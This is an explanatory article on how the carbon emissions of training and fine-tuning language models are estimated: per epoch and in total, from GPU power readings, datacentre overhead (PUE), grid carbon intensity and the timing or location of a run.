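# Carbon emissions of training and fine-tuning language models, per epoch and in total

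## What a carbon figure for a training run describes

Training a neural network uses electricity, and generating electricity usually releases greenhouse gases. A carbon figure for a training run is an estimate of the emissions from that run, from the program's start to its end. These estimates vary enormously. In *Tug of Watts*, Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026) adapted a small language model to medical exam questions on a single graphics processor (GPU) and estimated the emissions at 26 grams. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) gives a figure about twenty million times as large, 552 tonnes, for GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI trained in 2020.

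A carbon figure for a training run can refer to the whole run or to one epoch, a single pass over the training data. The two are easy to confuse, but a longer run can have higher total emissions and lower emissions per epoch.

### Batches, steps and epochs

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training is the search for weights that make the predictions good. The program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the right answers. It then works out how each weight contributed to the loss and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each update is called a step. An epoch is one pass through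 every example in the dataset, and training can continue for more than one epoch.

In their medical runs, Sudhi and colleagues used 29,078 training examples in batches of 32, so an epoch took 909 steps. They allowed at most five epochs, or 4,545 steps, and stopped a run early if the loss on questions outside the training data failed to fall by at least 0.0001 in five consecutive periodic tests. The number of epochs was therefore unknown until a run ended. The paper's fine-tuning table lists time, energy and emissions for each model but not the number of epochs, so a reader cannot calculate per-epoch figures from it.

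Training steps and epochs vary in size. A step on 512 examples takes more computation than a step on 32 with the same model, and the length of an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. A carbon figure per step or per epoch is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size, dataset and model.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining, the first and longest stage in making a language model, trains a network from scratch on a huge quantity of general text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further, on a much smaller dataset, for a particular task or style of answer. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review, attributes the lower energy use of fine-tuning mainly to its smaller dataset.

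How much lower depends on what the later training involves. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) accounts for each stage of training Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 1,423 megawatt-hours. The stages specific to its instruction-following variant took 5.7 megawatt-hours, about 250 times less. Those specific to its reasoning variant took 98, mostly because that model had to generate very long answers to learn from. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which covers many models, finds that fine-tuned ones contribute only a minor share of total training emissions. They emit more per unit of computation, however, because people tend to fine-tune on smaller, less efficient machines.

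The runs in *Tug of Watts* used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Full fine-tuning changes all the weights of the model. LoRA leaves them as they are and trains some small matrices alongside. In an ordinary layer the network multiplies its input x by a large table of weights W, with k rows and d columns. LoRA adds a second term:

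y = Wx + BAx

Here A has r rows and d columns, B has k rows and r columns, and r is small. If k and d are both 4,096 and r is 8, W holds about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, B usually starts at zero, so the extra term contributes nothing at first. After training, the product BA can be added into W, so the adapted model needs no more resources to run than the original.

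For GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 and the GPU memory by a factor of three. Energy use does not fall 10,000-fold, because every example still has to pass through the full-sized model at every step. The method saves much of the work and memory that goes into updating weights, and *LoRA* reports faster training than full fine-tuning.

### Power, energy and emissions

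Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts or kilowatts. Energy is the amount of electricity it has used, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A machine drawing one kilowatt for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour. A training run draws some amount of power at each moment, and its energy use is the total over a period of time.

Two training runs in *Tug of Watts* differed about fortyfold in energy use, almost entirely because one ran much longer. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, trained for under 13 minutes and used 0.069 kWh. The largest, with 14 billion, trained for 7 hours 46 minutes and used 2.752 kWh. Average power was nearly the same, at about 0.33 kW for the first and 0.35 kW for the second.

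Power does move about during a run. It drops while a GPU waits for data, for example. The exact energy is the sum of the power over every instant, which Ribeiro, Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, write as an integral:

E = (1 / 3,600,000) ∫ P(t) dt

P is in watts and t is in seconds, and the division converts watt-seconds to kilowatt-hours. Multiplying the average power by the running time gives the same result.

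Emissions are usually reported in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). Power generation releases methane and nitrous oxide as well as carbon dioxide, and CO2e puts these gases on one scale according to how much they warm the climate and how long they last. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) uses "CO2" for carbon dioxide alone and "CO2e" for the combined measure, but many papers use the terms less carefully. Converting energy use to emissions requires the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the kilograms of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour. It is high where the grid runs on coal and gas and low where it runs on nuclear, wind or hydroelectric power.

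A training run can use less energy than another and still emit more if its electricity is more carbon-intensive. In *Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model*, Leguillier, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) trained a series of networks to recognise people by their voices, each for 42 epochs on the same type of GPU in France. A network with 200 layers used 222.5 kWh and emitted 3.09 kilograms, or 14 grams per kilowatt-hour. One with 101 layers used only 135.3 kWh but emitted 4.26 kilograms, or 32 grams per kilowatt-hour. The paper does not explain the gap, but its monitoring software can follow the French grid's carbon intensity in real time, so the most likely cause is that the two jobs ran at different times. At the paper's own round figure for France, 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the deeper network would have emitted more, at 11.1 kilograms against 6.8. Kilowatt-hours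 are therefore a better basis for comparing what the two networks take to train.

### The basic equation

Most estimates come from a single multiplication:

emissions = average computing power × time × PUE × carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a datacentre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20 per cent to the equipment's energy use.

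For example, one GPU server might draw 0.5 kilowatts on average and train for two hours in a datacentre with a PUE of 1.2, on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour.

- Server: 0.5 kW × 2 h = 1.0 kWh
- Whole datacentre: 1.0 kWh × 1.2 = 1.2 kWh
- Emissions: 1.2 kWh × 0.4 kg/kWh = 0.48 kg CO2e

The equation has no term for the number of epochs. More epochs increase the result by keeping the server busy for longer. The time in the equation includes both the training steps and loading the model beforehand.

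One can also run the equation backwards to infer the inputs to a published figure. Sudhi and colleagues used a carbon intensity of about 0.328 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for Germany, but their emissions divided by their energy come to 0.381. The ratio of these two numbers implies a PUE of about 1.16.

The same check shows that two energy figures in a table Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce from earlier work measure different things. The table lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3 and 433 for BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size. Multiplying GPT-3's energy by its carbon intensity of 429 grams per kilowatt-hour gives 552 tonnes, which is the table's figure with PUE included, so the 1,287 must already include the datacentre's overhead. BLOOM's 433 at 57 grams gives 25 tonnes, which must be multiplied by its PUE of 1.2 to reach the table's 30. The emissions figures are comparable on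 this point because both include overhead, and GPT-3's is about 18 times higher, mostly because its grid was more carbon-intensive.

### Per epoch and in total

Here is the central question in two lines, with invented numbers:

- 1 epoch: total 0.30 kg, average 0.30 kg per epoch
- 5 epochs: total 0.70 kg, average 0.14 kg per epoch

Average emissions per epoch have fallen by more than half even though the total has more than doubled, because some emissions, such as those from loading the model, occur only once however long the run lasts.

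Ribeiro and colleagues measured something similar, using steps instead of epochs. They studied federated learning, in which many computers each train a copy of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. They simulated this on one GPU at a time, with 50 rounds of training and five participants in each round. Raising the number of steps per participant from 10 to 100 increased total energy use by a factor of roughly six to eight, so the average step used 20 to 40 per cent less energy. The measurement included loading the model, combining the results and saving the model, work that does not grow with the number of steps. They ran each setting only once, so the exact factors are unreliable, but a sixfold rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

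The total matters to someone choosing how long to train. In that experiment, the longer runs gained almost no accuracy on two of the three types of GPU, so a falling average per step would have been a poor reason to prefer them. A falling average also does not mean that later epochs use little energy. Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023), in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?*, trained an image-cleaning network for different numbers of epochs and found that the time and energy per epoch stayed constant. *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning* (2026) reports that one model's energy use rose significantly on every measure when training increased from the default 60 epochs to 72.

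Comparing two training methods by energy per epoch can mislead, because they may need different numbers of epochs to get equally good results. *A Parallel Alternative for Energy-Efficient Neural Network Training and Inferencing* (Seal, Alam and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of splitting a network across 256 GPUs. The new method used slightly more energy per epoch than the standard one, 6,950 joules against 6,874, but reached the same loss in 232 epochs instead of 453, so its total was about half, 0.45 kWh against 0.86. Energy per epoch can also make a new method look better than it is. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (Spyra and Dzwinel, 2025) tests an algorithm that used 12.5 to 19.9 per cent less energy than the standard one on the largest networks when both made about the same number of passes over the data, but it needed 3.5 to 4.5 times as many passes to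 reach its own best accuracy.

To interpret a published carbon figure, a reader has to know what it includes. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports about 30 kilograms, calculated from 88 hours on one GPU at its rated power of 0.70 kilowatts and a carbon intensity of 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The calculation omits power usage effectiveness (PUE), and a PUE of 1.2 would raise the result to 36 kilograms. The 88 hours also cover all the completed experiments in the paper, on more than one model, so dividing the 30 kilograms by the number of epochs in one run would not give that run's emissions per epoch.

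## How much power the hardware draws

The 30-kilogram figure for the legal reward models assumes that the GPU drew its rated power throughout. Rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), is the maker's stated design power for a chip. Many estimates use it because researchers often have no record of what the hardware drew. A GPU usually draws less than its rating, which makes the estimate too high, but leaving out the electricity used by the equipment around the GPU makes it too low.

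### From the chip to the building

A training server, or node, typically holds four or eight GPUs. It also has ordinary processors (CPUs) that prepare data and issue instructions, plus memory, network cards and fans. The servers in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) have two CPUs and four H100s, a type of NVIDIA datacentre GPU. Each H100 is rated at 700 watts and drew 72.5 watts when idle. Each CPU is rated at 360 watts and drew about 64 watts when idle.

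The parts outside the GPUs account for the largest share of a server's power when its workload is light. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and found that it drew 1.86 kilowatts while idle. If its GPUs also idled at 72.5 watts each, together they drew 0.58 kilowatts, less than a third of the total.

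Some electricity turns to heat each time equipment converts it to a different voltage on the way to the chip. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the efficiency of the power supply chain for H100s at 0.90, so delivering 700 watts to a GPU takes about 778 watts of input. When several servers train one model together, the network between them also draws power.

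PUE accounts for the energy used beyond the server's plug, by power distribution and by the pumps and external fans that cool the building. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment because a meter at the plug measures them together with the chips (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training*). PUE should therefore multiply the energy of the whole server, since multiplying only the GPU's energy leaves out the CPUs, memory and server fans.

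PUE varies widely between datacentres. Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020), in *Carbontracker*, present a program that logs energy use during training. They used a PUE of 1.58, the global average for 2018, and noted that Google reported 1.10 for its own datacentres. Using 1.58 instead of 1.10 raises an estimate by 44 per cent. PUE can also change within a single datacentre. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, used a PUE of 1.2 because they trained most of their models in a datacentre where it moved between 1.1 and 1.2 depending on how busy the datacentre was.

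### How far rated power is from measured power

The usual shortcut for estimating energy use is to multiply GPU-hours by the chip's rated power. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether busy or idle. Meta used this method in its 2023 report on its LLaMA language models. According to Morrison and colleagues, Meta assumed in its reports on the first three LLaMA generations that the GPUs drew their full rated power throughout training. The shortcut is appealing because anyone can apply it years later to a paper that gives only the type of chip and the hours.

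Newkirk and colleagues combined the Brookhaven measurements with power logs from MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed, to measure the error in estimates based on rated power. All the servers held eight H100s and had a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts. Across nine training runs, average power per server ranged from 4.6 to 7.79 kilowatts, or 45 to 76 per cent of the rating. Estimates from rated power were wrong by 27 to 37 per cent. A formula that accounted for how much computation each server had to do was wrong by 11.4 per cent on average.

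The server at Brookhaven did not reach its rated power even when Latif and colleagues ran its GPUs and CPUs as hard as possible. They recorded a median draw of 8.43 kilowatts. Datacentre operators sensibly use the rating to plan wiring and cooling, where too little capacity is a worse mistake than too much, but it is a poor basis for estimating energy use.

### Power sensors on the GPU

Most measurements of training energy come from a sensor on the GPU's circuit board. Current flows to the chip through a resistor with a very small, known resistance. The voltage across the resistor gives the current, and current times supply voltage gives power. NVIDIA's nvidia-smi program displays the result, and other software can read it through the NVML library.

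The documentation gives few details of how the power readings are produced, so Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs in *Part-time Power Measurements*. They ran a program that switched each GPU between high and low power at a controlled rate, then compared the readings with this known pattern. For the GPUs they had physical access to, they also put a separate meter between the power supply and the GPU.

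On the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, the power sensor gave a new reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading reflected only the last 25 milliseconds, so the sensor missed 75 per cent of the running time. If a GPU repeatedly worked for 50 milliseconds and rested for 50, the readings could show it as constantly busy or constantly at rest, depending on when the sampling started. In one test, the measured power draw for the same short calculation on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

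Other GPUs average their power readings over different windows. The V100, an older datacentre GPU, averages over 10 of every 20 milliseconds, and the RTX 3090, a gaming card, can report an average over the full 100 milliseconds. The GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, averages over 20 of every 100 milliseconds, and its "instant" GPU reading includes the CPU's power.

GPU power readings can also be either averaged or instantaneous. The default on an H100 is a one-second average, so the first readings after a program starts partly reflect what the GPU was doing before. NVIDIA added the instantaneous option in 2023, though *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that new values still arrive only about ten times a second.

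Yang and colleagues measured the energy used by nine test programs. Running each program once and accepting the readings uncorrected gave an average error of 39 per cent. They reduced this to about 5 per cent by repeating each program, inserting short delays so that the sensor sampled different parts of it, and discarding the earliest readings. The remaining error came mainly from the resistors, whose resistance is never exactly the stated value. NVIDIA gives the accuracy as plus or minus 5 watts, but the researchers found it was plus or minus 5 per cent, which is 35 watts on an H100 at full power.

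The 39 per cent figure is probably far too pessimistic for a training run. An hour of training produces about 36,000 readings, and unless the training steps are synchronised with the sensor, those readings fall at every point of the step, so the errors from the gaps largely average out. These errors affect short measurements, such as a few seconds of loading, much more. The error from the resistor does not average out, but it is nearly constant for a given GPU, so comparisons between two runs on the same card are more reliable than comparisons between cards.

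### Energy counters

Many NVIDIA datacentre GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used, in thousandths of a joule. (A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.) A program can read the total before and after a run, and the difference is the energy the GPU used during the run. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies mainly on this counter, because power readings averaged over a second are too coarse for short bursts of work.

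Sources disagree about how far to trust the counter. Fischetti (2026), in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, calls it exact for measuring training runs. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) warns that naive use of it is unreliable on the A100 and H100, because the power sensor samples only about a quarter of the running time. It cites Yang and colleagues, who tested the power readings and not the counter, so the warning applies to the counter only if the counter uses the same partial samples. Both sources could also be right about their own hardware. Fischetti ran 138 of the 144 main experiments on a T4, an NVIDIA Turing card, and Yang and colleagues found no sampling gap in the Turing cards they tested.

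Many workstation and gaming cards lack the counter altogether. On those, software has to take repeated power readings and add them up over time.

### Meters outside the GPU

A meter on the server's power supply or at the wall covers the CPUs, memory, fans and conversion losses that a GPU sensor leaves out, but it is difficult to decide how much of the reading belongs to the training run.

Fischetti measured energy use on two clusters by reading the server's total power through its management system. On the first, other people's jobs were running on the same server, and the reading overstated the training job's energy about elevenfold. On the second, Fischetti had the server to himself. During one run, the server used 210.9 kilojoules, 3.9 times the 54.5 kilojoules measured by the sensor on the GPU in use. The server's total included the energy used by seven other GPUs that sat idle throughout.

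Starting the job raised the server's power draw by 349 watts over idle and the GPU's by 270. The rest of the server accounted for the other 80 watts or so. This comes from a single run, so the exact number is not very reliable.

Whether to subtract idle power depends on who is responsible for it. Anthony and colleagues argue for including it because the machines would not exist if nobody used them. That argument is persuasive for hardware someone has reserved, but less so for seven GPUs that other people could have been using. A fair figure for Fischetti's run could therefore lie anywhere between the GPU reading and the server reading.

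GPU sensors closely follow changes in the server's power. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, compared GPU readings with those of an external meter on two types of NVIDIA card. The relationship was almost perfectly linear, with a constant gap for the power drawn by the rest of the machine. GPU readings on such a machine understate the total but correctly show which of two workloads draws more power.

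A constant gap also limits how wrong a comparison between two runs can be. Let G be a run's GPU energy, t its duration and h the constant power of the rest of the server. The ratio of total energies for runs 1 and 2 is then

(G₁ + h t₁) / (G₂ + h t₂)

For any value of h, the ratio of total energies lies between G₁/G₂, the ratio of GPU energies, and t₁/t₂, the ratio of durations. Fischetti used this to check a method that trains on each batch four times in a row. In one comparison, the method used 1.442 times as much GPU energy as ordinary training and took 1.402 times as long. Its total energy use, including the rest of the server, was therefore at least 40 per cent higher.

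### The GPU's share of the total

When researchers have only a GPU reading, they often scale it up to cover the rest of the server. If the GPU uses a share s of the server's energy, they multiply the reading by 1/s.

Published figures for the GPU's share of energy use vary with the machine. Anthony and colleagues found that the GPU used about 50 to 60 per cent of the energy when they trained small networks to outline organs and blood vessels in medical images. This implies that total energy was between 1.67 and 2 times the GPU's energy. Their machine had one GPU and two CPUs, and an eight-GPU server would normally have a higher GPU share. They cite earlier tests on Lenovo servers in which GPUs used around 70 per cent of the energy, CPUs 15 per cent and memory 10 per cent, for a factor of about 1.43.

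For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues used 1.74 for everything outside the GPU up to the edge of the computing equipment, and a PUE of 1.2 for the building:

datacentre power = GPU power × 1.74 × 1.2 = GPU power × 2.088

With these factors, GPUs account for 57 per cent of the computing equipment's power and 48 per cent of the building's. The 57 per cent falls within the Carbontracker range, but this is weak support for it because the Carbontracker tests used a very different machine and counted only the GPU, CPUs and memory. The Olmo factor is meant to also cover other server and computing equipment. The 1.74 is also an estimate by Epoch AI, an outside research group, not a measurement of the servers that trained Olmo 3.

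An approximate factor is still better than none. In their 2025 paper on earlier Olmo models, Morrison and colleagues multiplied GPU power by PUE alone and described the result as a lower bound. Also multiplying by the factor of 1.74 would raise their energy estimate by 74 per cent.

### What lowers power during a run

Morrison and colleagues also logged GPU power several times a second on one eight-GPU server at the start of training for OLMo 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. While the model was training, the average GPU drew more than 600 watts, over 85 per cent of its 700-watt rating. At intervals the draw fell to just over 100 watts, about 15 per cent of the rating.

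The drops came when the program saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state that allows training to resume after a failure. The GPUs were almost idle until the copy was complete. The team later made saving faster, so the trace does not show how much time a well-tuned run loses this way.

A pause in training lowers average power but increases the run's total energy use. For example, a GPU that trains for 100 hours at 600 watts uses 60 kilowatt-hours. If it also spends 2 hours saving checkpoints at 100 watts, the total rises to 60.2 kilowatt-hours and average power falls to about 590 watts. An estimate based on the GPU's rated power of 700 watts would count 1.4 kilowatt-hours for saving the checkpoints, seven times the actual 0.2.

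Communication causes waiting too. GPUs that share a training job have to exchange results, and some stand idle until others catch up. The MLPerf logs that Newkirk and colleagues analysed include the same LoRA fine-tuning task, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, on different numbers of servers:

| Servers | Average power per server | Duration | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.78 kW | 0.50 h | 3.39 kWh |
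| 8 | 7.73 kW | 0.09 h | 5.43 kWh |
| 64 | 5.91 kW | 0.03 h | 12.10 kWh |

Using 64 servers instead of one made the run roughly 17 times shorter but increased energy use by a factor of 3.6. Communication between servers is a likely reason, but the 64-server run also used batches eight times as large, and it lasted under two minutes, which left little time at full power. The run with the lowest average power per server used the most energy, so average power alone would have been misleading.

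GPUs may also wait for data. Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which one group of GPUs generated answers and another used them to update the model. Generating answers took much longer, so the GPUs doing the updates were idle about 75 per cent of the time. Morrison and colleagues put the power draw of these GPUs at 130 to 220 watts, compared with about 600 watts for those generating answers. Using rated power would overstate the energy use of the waiting GPUs by a factor of three to five.

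Small batches also reduce power, because the GPU spends more of its time moving data in and out of memory and less on arithmetic. Enskat and Wiesner measured an A100 at 189 watts with one example per batch and 307 watts with 128. The larger batch drew 1.6 times the power but raised the rate of useful arithmetic about seventyfold. The common "GPU utilisation" figure hides much of this difference because it measures only the proportion of time in which the GPU is running anything at all. On one AMD card, it stayed at 100 per cent for every batch size.

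Batch size can have a large effect on energy per epoch. Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier for 200 epochs with batches of 512 and again with batches of 4,096. With the smaller batches, the server drew a median of 4.68 kilowatts, but the run took more than 26 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours, or 0.62 per epoch. With the larger batches, the server drew a median of 6.26 kilowatts, but the run took just over 5 hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours, or 0.15 per epoch. The fourfold difference came entirely from how efficiently the hardware processed each epoch. As with any per-epoch comparison, the two models may not have been equally accurate.

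### One run counted three ways

The energy figure for the longest language-model run at Brookhaven depends heavily on how it is calculated. Latif and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about images, using the server's eight H100s for 8 hours. Measured at the rack, the server averaged 7.79 kilowatts and used 62.4 kilowatt-hours. The calculation below assumes a GPU reading of 600 watts, taken from the OLMo 2 trace on the same type of chip, and a PUE of 1.2.

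| Method | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Rated GPU power | 8 × 0.70 kW × 8 h | 44.8 kWh |
| Measured GPU power | 8 × 0.60 kW × 8 h | 38.4 kWh |
| Measured server power with PUE | 62.4 kWh × 1.2 | 74.8 kWh |

The highest figure is almost twice the lowest. Rated GPU power overstates the GPUs' own energy use by 17 per cent, but is 28 per cent below what the server used, even before cooling is counted. An estimate from rated power is therefore not necessarily an upper limit, because the rating may not cover all the equipment. The rating for the whole server, 10.2 kilowatts, overestimates the server's energy use, giving 81.6 kilowatt-hours, or 97.9 with PUE.

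Multiplying the GPU figure by the Olmo 3 factor of 2.088 gives 80.2 kilowatt-hours, about 7 per cent above the figure from the server's meter. That is reasonably close for a factor taken from elsewhere, but the check is rough because it relies on the borrowed figure of 600 watts.

Figures for energy per epoch vary just as widely. Two papers could describe identical training and report per-epoch figures that differ by a factor of two because one counted only the GPUs' energy and the other counted the whole building's. Using rated power can also distort how a run's energy is divided between start-up and epochs. It assumes the same power draw in every hour, so if the GPUs are mostly waiting during start-up, it overstates start-up energy more than epoch energy.

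## How electricity is converted into emissions

A run's emissions are calculated by multiplying its energy use by the carbon intensity of the electricity. A published intensity depends on choices about which area and period it covers, which power stations it counts, and which of their emissions it includes. The choice of area alone can change the result about elevenfold, compared with a factor of two between ways of measuring the energy.

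### Where the run takes place

A national average can be badly wrong for a particular datacentre. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), Guidi, Dominici and colleagues collected data on 403 very large American datacentres that operated between May 2024 and April 2025. They put the average carbon intensity of US electricity at 369 grams per kilowatt-hour and found that the electricity the datacentres used was 52 per cent more carbon-intensive, at about 561 grams. Fossil fuels supplied almost 60 per cent of the datacentres' electricity.

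The table applies four recent carbon intensities to the longest medical fine-tuning run in *Tug of Watts*, which used 2.752 kilowatt-hours. The French intensity is the round number from the speaker verification study, and the German one is the value that Sudhi and colleagues used.

| Electricity | Carbon intensity | Emissions from 2.752 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| France | 50 g/kWh | 0.14 kg |
| Germany | 328 g/kWh | 0.90 kg |
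| US average | 369 g/kWh | 1.02 kg |
| Large US datacentres | 561 g/kWh | 1.54 kg |

These intensities come from different sources, which may not count the same emissions. The American figures, for instance, cover only carbon dioxide. The small gap between Germany and the US average therefore means little, but the gap between France and the American datacentres is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

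Some datacentres do not rely on the grid. Developers facing long waits for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired power stations, and BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that these emit more per kilowatt-hour than the grid in the markets where developers build them. Emissions from a training run at such a site should be calculated using the gas plant's carbon intensity, because the local grid average would understate them.

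### Four epochs on a changing grid

Carbon intensity also changes from hour to hour as demand rises and falls, the wind drops or the sun sets. A run's emissions are therefore a sum, in which each period's energy E is multiplied by that period's intensity I:

emissions = E₁I₁ + E₂I₂ + E₃I₃ + …

Suppose a run has four epochs and each uses 10 kilowatt-hours. The first two take place in the afternoon, when solar power is plentiful, and the last two in the evening.

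| Epoch | Energy | Carbon intensity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kWh | 100 g/kWh | 1 kg |
| 2 | 10 kWh | 100 g/kWh | 1 kg |
| 3 | 10 kWh | 400 g/kWh | 4 kg |
| 4 | 10 kWh | 400 g/kWh | 4 kg |

The four epochs' emissions total 10 kilograms. Multiplying the first epoch's emissions by four would give an estimate of 4 kilograms. If the run had started in the evening and finished during hours with cleaner electricity, the same method would have given 16 kilograms, though the total would still have been 10. The average is 2.5 kilograms per epoch, but no single epoch emitted that amount.

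Emissions per epoch quadrupled between the second epoch and the third because the carbon intensity of the electricity rose, while the training itself stayed the same. A rise like this is therefore not evidence that later epochs are less efficient. Comparing energy use per epoch would make this clear.

The run here uses 40 kilowatt-hours and emits 10 kilograms. A single intensity for the whole run gives that total only if it is 250 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average over the hours of the run. An annual average of 200 grams would give 8 kilograms. Even the average over the right hours gives the wrong total if energy use is uneven. If the first two epochs used 15 kilowatt-hours each and the last two used 5 each, the run would emit 7 kilograms, but the 250-gram average would still give 10. Annual figures work better for a run that lasts months, because it passes through many days and nights.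 For a run of a few hours, the times when energy was used are worth recording.

### Average and marginal intensity

So far, "carbon intensity" has meant the average for a grid, which is the total emissions from its power stations divided by the total electricity they generate. Marginal intensity covers only the power stations that respond to a change in demand. When a training job starts, the output of nuclear plants and wind farms usually stays the same, and another plant, often gas-fired, increases its output.

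A grid's average and marginal emissions intensities can differ widely. Imagine a grid that generates 1,000 megawatt-hours in an hour, 800 from nuclear and wind with no direct emissions and 200 from gas at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Total emissions are 80 tonnes, so the average is 80 grams per kilowatt-hour. If a gas plant meets any extra demand, the marginal intensity is 400 grams, five times the average. The marginal intensity can also be lower than the average. On a mostly coal-fired grid with more wind power than it can use at that moment, extra demand might cause almost no emissions.

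The average is the natural choice for dividing up responsibility, because the customers' shares add up to the total emissions. If every customer on the imaginary grid multiplied their energy by the average of 80 grams, they would report the 80 tonnes that the power stations emitted. With the marginal figure, they would report 400 tonnes, five times the actual emissions.

A grid's average carbon intensity can be misleading for decisions such as whether to train tonight or tomorrow. These decisions depend on how much emissions would change, which is determined by the power plants that would respond to the change in demand. *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues, 2022) uses marginal data for this reason.

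Marginal intensity is difficult to determine, mainly because nobody can observe it directly. A power station's meter records how much electricity the station generated, but analysts have to estimate how much it would have generated without a particular training job. The estimate also depends on the time scale. One extra job makes an existing plant generate more, but years of growing demand lead companies to build new plants, which may be cleaner or dirtier than the existing ones. Slides from GHG Protocol, the body that writes the most widely used rules for corporate emissions, list how to weight these two effects as an open question. Marginal figures are therefore less certain, though they are better suited to the choice they are meant to inform.

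### Direct and life-cycle emissions

Direct emissions come from burning fuel at the power station. Life-cycle emissions also include those from extracting and transporting the fuel, methane leaked in the process, and those from building the power station, wind turbine or solar panel.

The choice between direct and life-cycle intensity matters most, in relative terms, on clean grids. Wind farms have life-cycle emissions but no direct ones, so switching from direct to life-cycle intensity can raise a clean grid's figure by a large percentage. On a coal-heavy grid, burning fuel at the plant causes most of the emissions under either measure. Comparing a direct figure for one country with a life-cycle figure for another therefore makes the first look cleaner than it is. Life-cycle intensity covers the equipment that generates the electricity, but the manufacture of the GPUs that use it is counted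 separately.

### What moving or delaying a job can save

Dodge and colleagues tested how much a researcher could cut emissions by choosing where and when to train. They measured the GPU energy of 11 training jobs, which ranged from image classifiers that took less than half an hour on one GPU to a language model with 6.1 billion parameters that ran for eight days on 256 GPUs. They then calculated what each job would have emitted in 16 regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud (nine in North America, six in Europe and one in Australia). For this they used marginal carbon intensities for 2020, at five-minute intervals, from the nonprofit WattTime.

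Region made the largest difference to emissions. Pretraining a small version of BERT, an early language model, for 36 hours would have emitted about 7 kilograms in the cleanest region and 26 in the dirtiest. The averages across all the jobs were 200 and 755 grams per kilowatt-hour. *Cutting the Carbon Cost of Training*, a summary of the research, names France and Norway as low-carbon regions and the central United States and Germany as high-carbon ones. The large language model was about 13 per cent trained after its eight days. Dodge and colleagues estimated that finishing it would have emitted 21 to 78 tonnes, depending on the region.

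Time of day mattered less. Fine-tuning BERT for six hours in the central US region emitted up to 8 per cent more when started at midnight than at six in the morning.

The researchers also simulated two ways of using this variation. The first delays the start to the time within a set window that gives the lowest emissions, then runs the job without a break. The second pauses the job when the grid's electricity is carbon-intensive and resumes it when the electricity is cleaner. The table gives the average savings across all regions and the whole year, both when the job is allowed 24 extra hours and when it is allowed to take up to twice as long.

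| Job | Length | Delay, 24 h extra | Pause, 24 h extra | Delay, up to double | Pause, up to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (DenseNet 201) | 0.4 h | 25.9% | 27.1% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| BERT fine-tuning | 6 h | 14.5% | 19.0% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| BERT pretraining | 36 h | 3.4% | 8.5% | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| 6.1-billion-parameter model | 192 h | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 11.4% |

A half-hour job can run entirely during the part of the day when electricity is cleanest. An eight-day job runs through every hour of the day whenever it starts, so delaying it by a day has almost no effect on its emissions. If jobs can be paused and take up to twice as long, the long job benefits more, because it gains eight days in which to avoid high-emission periods, while the short job gains only half an hour. In the best region, pausing cut the large model's emissions by about 25 per cent, much more than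 the average across regions.

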